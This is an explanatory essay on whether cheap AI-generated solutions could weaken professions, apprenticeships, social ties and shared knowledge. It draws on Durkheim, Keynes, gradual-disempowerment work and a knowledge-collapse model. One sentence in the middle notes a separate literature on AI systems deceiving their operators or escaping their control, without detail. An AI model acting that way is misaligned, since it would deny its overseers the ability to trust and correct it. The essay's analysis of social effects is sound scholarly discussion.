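# Could an abundance of AI-generated solutions erode the social structures that depend on human skill?

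## What is the claim, and what would count as erosion?

Much of social life depends on some people being able to do things that others need and cannot do for themselves. Patients depend on doctors, and young doctors depend on older ones to teach them. Towns grew up around shipyards and mills where the work took years to learn. Since the early 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to produce some of what skilled people produce, including computer code and mathematical proofs, often at a tiny fraction of the cost. Economists, legal scholars and AI researchers disagree about how this will affect the social arrangements that formed around scarce skill, and about whether a society that lost many of them within a few years would still hold together.

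Suppose a firm of eight people builds booking websites for hotels. A newcomer spends the first year on small repairs. A senior programmer reviews each one before it goes live, sends half of them back and explains why. After about five years, the newcomer is reviewing other people's repairs. The hotel owner can't judge this work and has to trust the firm, which has reason to be trustworthy because it depends on repeat customers. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026), an essay on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes plentiful and what becomes rare as a result, describes programmers like these as "modern artisans" who could earn six figures straight out of college. Now suppose the owner types a description of the site into an AI model instead. OpenAI's launch page for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra lists building a website and checking that its features work alongside filling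 in forms and tidying a calendar. The owner has a working site by evening and doesn't call the firm, and the next year the firm hires no newcomer.

The owner has encountered an *abundance of solutions*, a state in which correct answers, designs, proofs or diagnoses cost so little that human skill no longer limits their supply. The firm was a *skill-dependent structure*, a lasting arrangement between people that works because some of them can do what others need and cannot do themselves. Professions, apprenticeships, research communities and some towns are also skill-dependent structures. *Transmission*, which took place between the senior programmer and the newcomer, is the passing of skill and understanding from experienced people to newcomers, mostly through shared work. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the task. Failure to acquire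 a skill is harder to notice, since the person never had it. *Social cohesion* is how far members of a society trust one another, take part in common life and feel they belong. Researchers measure it through survey questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, and through behaviour such as voting, volunteering and joining clubs.

Mathematics comes closest to such abundance. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the checking software's maintainers certified it a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It took months of expert guidance, so it is better evidence that AI can solve hard problems than that solutions are abundant.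 Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, compares it with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt, which is closer to abundance. AI is further from doing whole jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That comparison excludes physical work, dealings with people and most actual jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

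### Four claims of rising strength

People who worry about the website firm usually also worry about something larger, and arguments tend to shift from one to the other. Numbering the stages makes the shift easier to see.

1. One skilled group shrinks or changes. Fewer people build websites for a living, or they do different work under the old job title.
2. An institution loses its function. The firm or the profession still exists, but it no longer trains anyone, or nobody relies on its judgement.
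3. Cohesion falls across a society. Trust, participation and belonging decline among people in general, including those who never wrote a line of code.
4. Social order breaks down lastingly. Rules stop holding, and a generation later they still don't hold.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, an article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, recounts how gunpowder put archers and swordsmen out of work, printing replaced scribes, and personal computers replaced secretaries. People lost jobs and skills each time, but the article counts each change as progress for society. Offices kept writing letters after the secretaries left. Even a long list of vanished trades is evidence only for claim 1.

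Claim 2 can also come true while claim 1 stays false, and employment figures would not show it. Suppose the website firm keeps all eight people, its customers and its revenue, but the newcomers hand their repairs to an AI model and the seniors approve them with little checking. When the seniors retire ten years later, nobody left at the firm can tell a good repair from a bad one. To detect this, a researcher would have to find out what the newcomers can do without the model and whom they ask when they get stuck.

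Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, give the boldest version of claim 2. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that the affordances of AI systems (the kinds of use that a design makes easy) erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from one another. They call current systems a "death sentence for civic institutions" such as universities, a free press and the rule of law. One can accept that AI has these effects and still doubt that it will destroy institutions, because Hartzog and Silbey themselves describe the ability to evolve and adapt as the great strength of institutions. They hold that AI attacks this ability too. Their argument most needs evidence for this claim, which would have to come from particular cases, such as a court or a newspaper that changed its rules to cope with AI and failed anyway.

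Getting from claim 2 to claim 3 requires assuming that people who lose one source of trust and belonging don't find it in another. Most people have several. The programmer may also have a choir and a football club, and the hotel owner may never have considered the firm a social tie. Cohesion can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, observes that religion and civic life have weakened, perhaps over centuries, and that trust in universities, the media and government has collapsed. A graph of falling trust from 2023 onward would therefore be weak evidence for claim 3 by itself. Better evidence would show trust or participation falling faster than before, and falling most among the people and places that first had plentiful AI-generated solutions.

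A review of Hartzog and Silbey's article on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, reaches claim 4 in a single sentence. It goes from people who have grown unused to the friction of dealing with others, to people who won't respect institutions, to "social chaos or the rule of the powerful". The reviewer then invites readers to look around them. None of these steps rests on a measurement of cohesion, and even a well-measured fall in cohesion wouldn't show that chaos or rule by the powerful follows. French respondents have reported low trust in strangers in international surveys for some forty years, and France has kept its courts, elections and tax offices running.

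### Three worries that resemble it

Unemployment is the worry most easily mistaken for erosion. Teslo cites a 2026 Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% said they were worried about job loss from AI, the most common fear in every state. Teslo thinks this worry is about more than income, since work also gives people status, belonging and some control over their lives, and points to polling in which Americans overwhelmingly preferred a response to AI that creates good jobs over one that only pays income support. The polling is consistent with this reading but doesn't establish it, because people may also prefer a job if they doubt that government payments would last.

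The worry about social structures is separate from the worry about pay. Even if every programmer in the country drew a full salary for life, the newcomer would still have nobody to learn from, and the hotel owner would still have no reason to ring. John Maynard Keynes raised a version of this worry in 1930, when he wrote that an end to scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) quote him in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* and add that people may come to feel socially useless even if they go on working. They also compared 417 occupations. On 2013 estimates of how easily machines could do each job, the most automatable jobs had the lowest satisfaction and meaning. On 2023 estimates, which take in language models, the relation weakened or even reversed, and the exposed jobs now included those of teachers,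 therapists and senior executives. Different teams produced the two sets of estimates using different methods, which may explain part of the reversal. A job can also be exposed to AI without being replaced by it. But if even half of the shift is real, AI has started to reach work that people would miss for reasons other than pay.

A separate literature deals with AI that acts against people, for instance by deceiving its operators or escaping their control. Erosion requires nothing of the kind. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, reports Hartzog and Silbey's view that in most instances AI does its damage while working exactly as intended. The paper *Obsolescence without hostility* describes the same possibility for human meaning: advanced AI might wear away the social conditions that produce it without conflict, coercion or displacement, if what people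 do no longer makes much difference to how things turn out. (Gradual disempowerment, the theory that people could lose influence over economies and governments by small steps, is a near relative, though its main subject is power.)

Complaints that AI output is poor count against the erosion claim. A hotel owner will go back to the firm if an AI-made site loses bookings, but has no reason to if the site works. In a conversation for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss how AI can undermine expertise through its accuracy as well as its inaccuracy, and the erosion claim depends only on the accuracy. Developers therefore can't remove the problem by making their models more reliable, and they may well make it worse. Teslo, who has a background in biology and regards curing disease as a noble mission, argues that even the promise of curing disease would not be worth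 permanently sidelining most human beings. That is a value judgement that plenty of patients would reject, but it shows that the claim can still be made even if AI delivers the best solutions anyone has promised.

The Riemann proof is a real case of a correct solution that arrived before anyone understood it. As Torres notes, the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof, and Alpöge published no written version because the drafts ran past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians now openly disagree about whether a research community gains or loses something when this happens.

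### Two hypotheses

The *erosion hypothesis* is the view that abundant solutions will weaken skill-dependent structures faster than replacements form, and that cohesion will fall. In its strongest form, it concerns the side effects of work and doesn't assume that people are lazy or that the machines are bad. The website firm set out to sell websites, and its work also happened to produce trust and competent successors. Once websites cost next to nothing, the firm can stop training newcomers without anyone deciding to, because nobody has a budget for it. People could build new arrangements, but that takes years, sometimes a whole career. AI can also reach many trades at once, so a programmer who would once have moved into a neighbouring trade may find that it is losing jobs too. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* adds that replacements might be slow to form because the more a person can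 do alone, the more they give up by taking time to work with somebody else.

The *adaptation hypothesis* is the view that old structures will shrink or change while new ones form, and that cohesion will recover or hold. Its defenders can grant all of claim 1 and much of claim 2. They argue that people need one another for far more than answers, since someone still has to decide what is worth building and take the blame when it goes wrong. Plentiful answers may also lead to harder questions. The essay on abundances raises this objection to its own argument, asking whether the printing press, the steam engine and the personal computer ended productive struggle or opened new directions for it. O'Neill and colleagues offer retirees, a large group already living without paid work, as proof that people whose identity doesn't depend on a job turn to community, care, learning and civic roles. The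 example is weaker than it looks, because most retirees have the skills, friends and standing they gained over some forty years at work, and a generation without those years would start with much less.

Both hypotheses expect the website firm to shrink, so proof that such firms had shrunk everywhere would favour neither. They disagree about whether something new will provide the training, trust and companionship the firm used to provide, for roughly the same people, before those are lost. Erosion in the full sense would then mean that a structure no longer serves its function, that no successor serves it for the same people, and that cohesion has dropped below its earlier trend where this happened most. This test is hard to apply because the adaptation hypothesis allows for a dip in cohesion that may later recover, so six years into a dip both hypotheses fit the same data. Anyone defending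 either hypothesis would have to say beforehand how long a dip they will allow.

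## Why would plentiful solutions weaken the ties between people?

The hotel owner and the website firm had a tie, though neither would have used the word. The owner needed a site, the firm could build one, and after a few years of phone calls and late repairs the owner trusted the people at the other end. Defenders of the erosion hypothesis think a great many ties are like this underneath. Written out as steps, their argument goes:

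1. Many lasting ties exist because some people can do what others need and cannot do for themselves.
2. Abundant solutions remove much of that need.
3. A tie weakens when the need behind it goes, unless something else keeps it going.
4. New ties form more slowly than old ones dissolve.
5. So ties thin out across a society, and cohesion falls.

That abundance removes need is nearly true by definition, but only for needs that a correct answer can meet. A model can read a scan, and the patient may still want somebody to sit with them afterwards. The claim that ties weaken without need carries most of the theory, and writers defend it differently depending on what they think need does for people. It can make them depend on one another, earn them respect, give them leverage over employers and governments, or give them something to do together. (Abundance may also cut off transmission, so that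 fewer people can do the work at all, but that is a loss of knowledge first and of ties second.)

### Mutual need

Some nineteenth-century critics of specialisation feared that it would isolate people in tasks that nobody else could appreciate. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that it could instead bind them together. Book 1 of *The Division of Labour in Society*, his 1893 dissertation, describes two ways for a society to hold together. Members of a clan are bound by their likeness, because they do and believe much the same things. Durkheim called this mechanical solidarity, by analogy with the molecules of a lifeless object. Specialists differ from one another, but each relies on others for what they can't do alone. He called this organic solidarity, after the organs of a body. His evidence came from law. He thought that as societies grew more specialised, penal rules against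 offending common beliefs made up a smaller share of the law, and rules that merely put things right between two parties, such as contract law, made up a larger one. Anthropologists have since criticised the facts he used about early societies, but his basic idea has lasted.

If one person with an AI model can do what used to take a dozen specialists, the specialists need one another less. They can't easily fall back on shared belief either, if Durkheim was right that it had to weaken before specialisation could develop.

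Durkheim considered how one bond, marriage, might change if specialisation reversed. He argued that the division of work between husbands and wives had made marriage durable, and that if it fell below a certain level, marriage would decay into fleeting relations. Since then, women in rich countries have taken up much the same paid work as men. Divorce is far more common than when he wrote in 1893, which fits his prediction, though changes in the law account for part of that. But many marriages still last for life, and spouses who could manage alone mostly say they stay for company. Need seems to have been only part of what kept couples together.

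Another fair objection is that modern people mostly depend on strangers. The hotel owner never met whoever wrote the payment software, and it's hard to see much of a social bond there. But organic solidarity requires dependence in both directions, and the software firm did depend on the owner, since it had to keep customers happy to stay in business. An owner who replaces the firm with an AI model still depends on a company, but that dependence runs one way, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users won't notice one hotel leaving.

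Ties between people also require rules. In *Division of Labor, Book 3*, Durkheim admits that specialists who depend on one another, such as employers and workers, often fight. He blamed *anomie*, a lack of settled rules for how people deal with each other. Medieval workers had often lodged with their employers or close by. Factories moved the two far apart, markets grew too wide for producers to see their customers, and all this happened too fast for the conflicting interests to find a balance. This offers some support for the adaptation hypothesis, since people can write new rules. But rules may do less for the newcomer who approves an AI model's repairs without understanding them, because Durkheim thought that work also fails to bind people when those doing it can't see what it is for. Allison Hurst, who edited the abridged text, reads that passage as a critique of deskilling.

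In *Suicide* (1897), Durkheim applied the idea of anomie to sudden wealth. People already knew that financial crashes raised the suicide rate, and Vienna's suicides rose from 141 in 1872 to 216 in 1874, at the height of a financial crisis. Durkheim found that good fortune seemed to have the same effect. After Italy completed its unification in 1870, industry boomed, wages rose by an estimated 35% between 1873 and 1889, and bread got cheaper, but the suicide rate also rose, from 29 per million in 1864–70 to 40.6 in 1877. Calabria, one of the poorest parts of the country, had almost no suicides. Durkheim concluded that disturbance of the social order does the harm, whether it makes people richer or poorer. In settled times, public opinion gives each occupation a rough idea of what it deserves and may hope for. A jump in wealth upsets that scale, people no longer know what it's reasonable to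 want, and "Time is required for the public conscience to reclassify men and things."

The evidence is weaker than the theory. Durkheim compared suicide totals for whole countries and regions, so he couldn't tell whether the people who died were the ones whose fortunes had changed. He attributed the largest rise, 90% in Prussia between 1875 and 1886, to the prosperity that followed German unification in 1871. But those years also followed the crash of 1873–74, which he had blamed for a jump in suicides in Frankfurt. If he was right about the mechanism, the damage depends on how fast plenty arrives, and it should pass once public opinion has settled on a new scale of what people can expect. He was gloomier about trade and industry, where he thought a century of constant change had made anomie permanent and people had come to regard it as normal.

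### Recognition

A reader commenting on Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, a 2026 essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, described a last family visit to a nature reserve with their father, who was retired, ill and mostly housebound. He was the local authority on identifying birds, and several strangers came over and asked, with some reverence, whether he was the person they thought he was. The reader added that phone apps now identify the birds.

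The commenter thinks people need status much as they need love and security, and that they get it through a reputation for being good at something. Someone could once be important on their street for diagnosing an engine by its sound, having beautiful handwriting, or knowing all the shortcuts. In each case a tool made the skill common, and the people known for it lost that importance. They were as skilled as before, but strangers no longer had a reason to approach them.

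Smith's view is milder. He wrote after OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and some mathematicians had reacted with despair. He argues that mathematicians will lose only what he calls heroism, the knowledge that one's rare ability removes a bottleneck for everybody else. He expects them to keep their jobs, because academic mathematicians in the United States earn perhaps $4–5 billion a year in total, about what Americans spend on bowling alleys, and because society already pays most of them for teaching and for understanding mathematics. He also expects them to keep some prestige, since most people can't follow a proof even when a machine provides it. He adds that most people never get to be heroes anyway, and that truck drivers find meaning in their children, friends, hobbies and civic organisations.

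This works better for mathematicians than for most people who are paid to solve problems. A country can afford to keep a few thousand researchers because it values human understanding of mathematics, but nobody values human understanding of hotel websites enough to pay for it once the sites build themselves. The truck driver example also weakens Smith's case more than Smith seems to notice. The bird expert worked anonymously for a failing corporation and got his standing from a hobby, as Smith recommends, but technology devalued that expertise too. On the other hand, machines devalued the skills on the commenter's list decades ago, and people kept finding new things to be good at. The commenter also mentions younger people who built their standing on internet skills and already complain that those are slipping away. So skills worth admiring keep appearing, but each may last for less time.

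The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that knowing things will earn less respect but doubts that this matters as much as scholars think. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk given at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) predicts that fewer people will be able to build a career like Cowen's own. Cowen expects status to go instead to charismatic people and to work that audiences care about because a particular human made it, such as Taylor Swift's songs. Since GPT-4 came out, Cowen has made about two and a half times as many appearances in person and has written fewer books. Cowen reckons that 85% of people outside universities would think a life with less reading and more meeting face to face sounds awesome.

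That is a useful warning to academics who mistake their own loss of rank for everybody's. Still, being admired differs from being useful. A charismatic speaker draws an audience, whereas the bird expert told his neighbours, one at a time, things they wanted to know. Anyone willing to spend years listening to birds could have done the same, but charisma is much harder to gain through effort. Cowen also expects about two-thirds of the well-schooled professionals who dominate London's law, finance and consulting to lose their position over 20 to 25 years, and notes that they raise the money for political parties and have a good deal of influence in them. Such a large change in who gets respected would test a society even if the total amount of respect stayed the same.

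### Bargaining power

Need also ties ordinary people to the organisations that govern and employ them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and these systems depend on people to run. They consider the second reason more important but harder to notice, because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

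Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because somebody wants their work. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. States have also depended on people. They needed taxes, soldiers and clerks, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote, and soldiers and clerks could refuse orders. Harmful ideas were limited too, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI does the work, generates the taxes through its owners' profits, guards the buildings and spreads the ideas, Kulveit and colleagues expect all of these restraints to weaken, even if every AI system does as its operators ask.

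Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people who bring them a return or who could remove them from power. Software companies, for example, once offered free laundry and fine cooking because programmers were scarce. When AI replaces labour, states and companies lose this reason to look after people. Drago and Laine grant that parents may always want human teachers, but argue that governments will have no incentive to fund the schools. Their title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. The record on this is mixed, as they admit in the case of Norway. They suggest watching the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on companies. It averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022, and a rise towards the 30% or so that Norway gets from oil would suggest that the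 curse had begun.

Much of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues explains why people who lose leverage in one system could fail to defend themselves through another. Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the state taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost a wage, the danger moves from the economy to the government, because citizens then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains a say over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct power would leave policy more exposed to whatever that content has taught them to want. Firms and students also speed up the loss of leverage when they stop investing in a skill as soon as they think a machine will have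 it.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this leaves out how people resist. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) points out that every feedback loop in such scenarios makes things worse. People seem to lose power gradually without organising, striking or voting for someone who promises to stop it, unlike in the past. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through. Fear of advanced AI might even set off a major social conflict before the AI arrives.

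The criticism is fair, since a model containing only reinforcing loops can produce only one ending. Kulveit and colleagues do have an answer, which is that those who resist the pressure to automate will lose out to those who don't. That is more convincing about firms than about governments, which can bind all the firms in a country at once, though governments compete with one another too. And resistance needs tools. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, so the leverage that Jedlička counts on is the same leverage that the paper expects to drain away. The two sides mostly disagree about timing, meaning whether people will act while their work still matters. Jedlička's alternative is not much comfort about cohesion either, because a society can avoid drifting into powerlessness by way of a conflict that leaves its members trusting each other less. (Movements do create strong ties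 among those who join them, as the unions did.)

A different reply is that institutions stopped responding to citizens long before AI. De Sio argues in *How three transformations blocked democratic responsiveness* that voters have changed little, but that changes in institutions have "quietly dismantled" the means by which Western democracies respond to them. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Governments needed citizens' work and taxes throughout those years, but this apparently did not give most people much influence over policy.

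This could mean that AI has less to destroy than the theory supposes, or that weak institutions will cope worse and so decline faster. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, which is vague enough to fit either conclusion. The finding by Gilens and Page seems to me a bigger problem for a strict version of the theory, in which institutions respond to people because they need them, than for a loose one, in which that need only guarantees people a minimum. The loose version fits the fact that governments that ignored the majority on many questions still paid for schools.

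Drago and Laine propose restoring people's leverage partly by giving each person an AI that serves only that person. An online essay, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that millions of such assistants may struggle to coordinate, while a state or corporation can act as a single body. Its preferred remedy is a state whose purpose is to strengthen its citizens, which brings back the worry about depending on the state.

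### Shared purpose

People who work on the same problem often become close, and they may not stay close once the problem has gone. The largest shared problem has been making a living, and Keynes wrote that mankind would lose its purpose when that struggle ended. His 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written partly to counter the pessimism of the early Great Depression, predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. People would have met their basic needs, and they might share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week, mostly to satisfy the old habit of working. Keynes looked forward to this age but dreaded the readjustment, because people might be "asked to discard" habits and instincts shaped by countless generations of struggle "within a few decades". He saw early signs of trouble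 in the unhappiness of well-off wives who no longer had to cook or clean, and in the behaviour of the rich, whom he regarded as an advance guard for everyone else. He was sure that people would make better use of plenty with a little more experience.

Keynes was right about the growth in wealth. Income per head in Britain and the United States is now roughly four to six times what it was in 1930, with a few years of his forecast still to run and despite a world war that he had assumed would not happen. But he was wrong about working hours. A full-time week in the late 1920s was about 48 hours, and the average worker in either country still works more than 30. Cowen calls the forecast of a 15-hour week "quite wrong" and observes that people took much of their extra leisure at the end of life, in longer and healthier retirements. They seem to have preferred to keep earning. Keynes had recognised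 that the wish to outdo one's neighbours might never be satisfied, but gave it too little weight.

Keynes's missed forecast shows that people don't readily give up work that still pays, but it doesn't show that the worry about purpose was mistaken. He expected people to stop working because they had enough, but over the past century an hour of work bought more each decade, which gave them a good reason to continue. The erosion hypothesis concerns a world in which nobody needs their work, and nobody has observed that yet. For now, AI appears to make some people work more. Cowen reports working harder because of it, and thinks an 18-year-old would be foolish to wait five years before learning to use it.

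The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a harder case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a "solved world" where technology has matured and governments work well. In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but people still have to exercise to be fit and still have to raise their children. In deep redundancy, a pill gives the benefits of exercise and a machine may be better with the children, so almost all effort loses its practical point. This goes well beyond what Keynes feared. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that life could be very good. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some real purposes might also survive because they come from other people or from tradition. For example, a friend who asks you to speak at a wedding wants the speech to come from you, even if someone or something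 else could give a better one.

That last kind of purpose matters most for cohesion, because it grows out of ties that already exist. It also suggests that people can need a particular person, and no number of correct answers will meet that need. But *Deep Utopia* is about whether life would be worth living in a world whose problems have already been solved well, so Bostrom leaves open what happens to people's ties during the transition to it.

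Cowen, by contrast, writes mainly about the transition, and he expects people to have a strong sense of purpose during it. He predicts that AI will force people to rebuild practically every institution they have, and that they will be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion. Many will travel to other countries to help fit AI into local life, and many more will gather data or argue about which authorities deserve to be obeyed. If he is right, this shared task will be bigger than any in history. But some of his examples involve very few people. In one, a think tank advertises for a single person who would use AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank. In another, a 15-year-old on Long Island runs a company with AI agents. Both have plenty of purpose, but they may have no coworkers to share it with.

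### The speed of repair

People can repair or replace the ties that these four mechanisms break. Specialists who no longer need each other can become friends, and a person who loses one reputation can earn another. Voters can demand a new settlement with the state, as they have before. The argument that cohesion would fall therefore depends on the assumption that new ties would form too slowly to replace the broken ones.

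Almost all versions of this argument assume that change comes faster than people can adapt to it. Durkheim thought public opinion took time to work out a new scale of worth. Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Kulveit and colleagues describe societies as slow to build up "antibodies" against new dangers such as online radicalisation. Drago and Laine accept that AI might one day help people coordinate and govern themselves better, but expect it to replace their labour first.

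An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rate at which people form new ties. Suppose a town has 1,000 working ties, loses 10% of them each year and forms 100 new ones, so the total stays at 1,000. Then AI raises the yearly loss to 20%, while people still form 100 ties a year. The total drops to 900 after one year, 820 after two and about 550 after ten, and would eventually settle at 500. Now suppose that in the tenth year people learn how to meet under the new conditions and begin forming 200 ties a year. The total passes 900 again about seven years later and keeps rising towards 1,000. The erosion and adaptation hypotheses are both compatible with this calculation, but they differ in the rates at which ties are lost and formed.

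Definitions can't tell us how many years a tie based on need will last after the need has gone, or how many years a new one will take to grow. Cowen notes that electricity took about 40 years to spread through the US economy. He expects AI to take less time than that, but much longer than the year or two that some people at AI companies imagine. A slow spread helps the adaptation hypothesis, because a firm that takes 15 years to wind down gives its staff time to form ties elsewhere. But the human habits that slow the adoption of AI may slow the founding of new clubs, professions and unions just as much, in which case the delay would help very little.

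So researchers have to count, following the same people before and after. The rates will also vary between trades and towns, depending on factors such as how old the workers are and whether they can afford to move. AI has not been doing skilled work long enough for there to be many such counts, so people on both sides turn to the history of earlier machines and the communities that lost their work to them.

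## Can cheap answers drain a community's shared knowledge?

When the senior programmer at the website firm tracked down a rare fault, the firm only wanted a working booking page. But the programmer also learned something about payment software in general, explained it to the newcomer, and perhaps wrote it up on a public forum where strangers could use it, though nobody paid for that part. If an AI model fixes the fault instead, the hotel owner is just as happy, but nobody writes the explanation. One missing explanation does no harm, but if programmers stop writing them, people in the trade may end up knowing less than they used to.

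Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this idea mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They describe how accurate AI advice could lead to *knowledge collapse*, in which too few people still make the effort to learn, and a community's shared knowledge falls to a low level from which it does not recover by itself. Social media posts soon announced that AI was mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge. In the most detailed published reply, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that the paper contains no such result, since collapse follows only under certain conditions.

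### How learning feeds the common stock

A doctor needs *general knowledge* that is useful to every doctor, such as how infections spread, and *context-specific knowledge* about one case, such as the patient's symptoms. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each kind makes the other more valuable, and that context-specific knowledge is useless by itself, because a doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't understand the disease still can't treat it.

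In the model, each period brings a new group of people who have to make two guesses, one about the general state of the world and one about their own situation. People put effort into learning because it improves their guesses about their own situation. Their learning also adds a little to general knowledge, which the community pools and passes on to the next group, though it becomes outdated as new diseases and treatments appear. Each person's contribution is too small to notice, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to study. Economists call this an externality, and it means that people learn less than would be best for everyone even before AI arrives.

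AI then offers each person a good guess about their own situation. In simplified form, the reward for a little more learning is

reward = constant × G(X) × g(Y)

Here X is the stock of general knowledge, and G(X) is the chance of getting the general part right. Y is how precisely someone knows their own situation from the AI's advice and their own effort combined, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision would help. Better advice raises Y, which lowers g(Y), so people study less. The next group then inherits a smaller X, which lowers G(X), so they study even less. The AI's advice stays just as accurate, but people gradually lose the general knowledge they need to use it.

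How far this goes depends mostly on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which people cut their learning when its reward falls by 1%. Above an elasticity of 4, a community can get stuck at zero general knowledge. At exactly 4, a 10% drop in the reward would cut effort by about a third. When the stock of knowledge is almost gone, the effort needed to keep it steady shrinks with the square of the stock, so half the stock takes a quarter of the effort. The effort people actually make shrinks with the stock raised to half the elasticity, so the two shrink at the same rate when the elasticity is 4. At an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts effort to an eighth, which is less than the quarter needed, and the remaining knowledge is lost. At an elasticity of 2, halving the stock only halves the effort, which is more than enough, and the stock grows back.

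With an elasticity above 4 and moderately accurate AI, there is a tipping point in a community's general knowledge. Communities that start above it settle at a high level, and those that start below it slide to zero. As AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the high level falls until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, every community slides to zero. The long-run stock of knowledge therefore falls only a little with each improvement in AI, until one more slight improvement makes it drop suddenly to zero.

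Welfare in the model is the benefit of good decisions minus the burden of the effort. It rises with AI accuracy at first and then falls, because more accuracy adds little to advice that is already good, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm as less remains. Welfare also rises and then falls when the elasticity is below 4, which summaries of the paper tend to leave out. There is no trap in that case, but as advice approaches perfection, effort disappears and welfare still falls to zero.

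### Worse advice as a remedy

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator could make AI advice less accurate to keep people learning. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first suspend the advice until that knowledge had recovered, and then allow it back with a permanent cap on accuracy. In the paper, a community that still knows enough can skip the suspension. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a three-page summary by the Stone Center, the MIT centre that published the paper, could easily leave readers thinking that every community needs it.

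The case for a suspension also depends on how the researchers measure welfare. They average it over an endless future, so a temporary loss counts for nothing, even if patients got worse advice for thirty years while doctors relearned medicine. The cap would also be hard to set. In a very large community with an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy at which general knowledge collapses. Nobody knows how to measure either level, and a regulator who aimed for the best one and overshot by a quarter would cause the collapse the cap was meant to prevent.

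Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any of this is politically feasible, since no company wants to make its product worse and no country that leads in AI wants to hold it back. They prefer the paper's other remedy, getting better at pooling what people learn, through professional bodies, open archives and universities. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But it has steeply diminishing returns, because a very large community would have to square its size to withstand AI that was twice as accurate.

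In a follow-up, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study AI systems that gather people's beliefs and feed them back. Systems trained on local or specialised material reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. People who all ask the same few models may therefore pool knowledge less well than a set of smaller communities would.

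### Fifteen quiet periods

A toy example, the present author's own and much cruder than the model it imitates, shows how a collapse might look to the people living through it. Let K be a community's shared knowledge and e the effort its members put into learning, with

K(next) = 0.9K + 10e

Suppose a community has K units of knowledge. Each period it loses a tenth of them as knowledge goes out of date and people retire, and learning adds 10e units, where e measures how much people learn on a scale from 0 to 1. With e = 1, K stays at 100, because the community loses ten units and gains ten. If AI help cuts e to 0.5, K drifts towards 50. Suppose also that once K is below 60, beginners find the subject too hard to get into and everyone stops learning. Then e = 0, and K falls towards zero.

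K is 95 after one period, about 80 after five and 67 after ten. It is just above 60 in period 15 and falls to 59 in period 16. People then stop learning, and K falls by a tenth each period, to 39 in period 20 and below 14 in period 30.

K drops by 5 in the first period and by little more than 1 in the fifteenth. The drop that takes it across the line is the smallest so far, but the next is nearly 6. A curve drawn through the figures before that jump would level off at 50, with the community knowing half as much as before but still functioning. Meanwhile, people might be working better than ever because the AI is doing more of the work. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a separate theoretical paper, makes a similar point about individuals, who can finish tasks faster while their ability to deal with unfamiliar ones grows more slowly.

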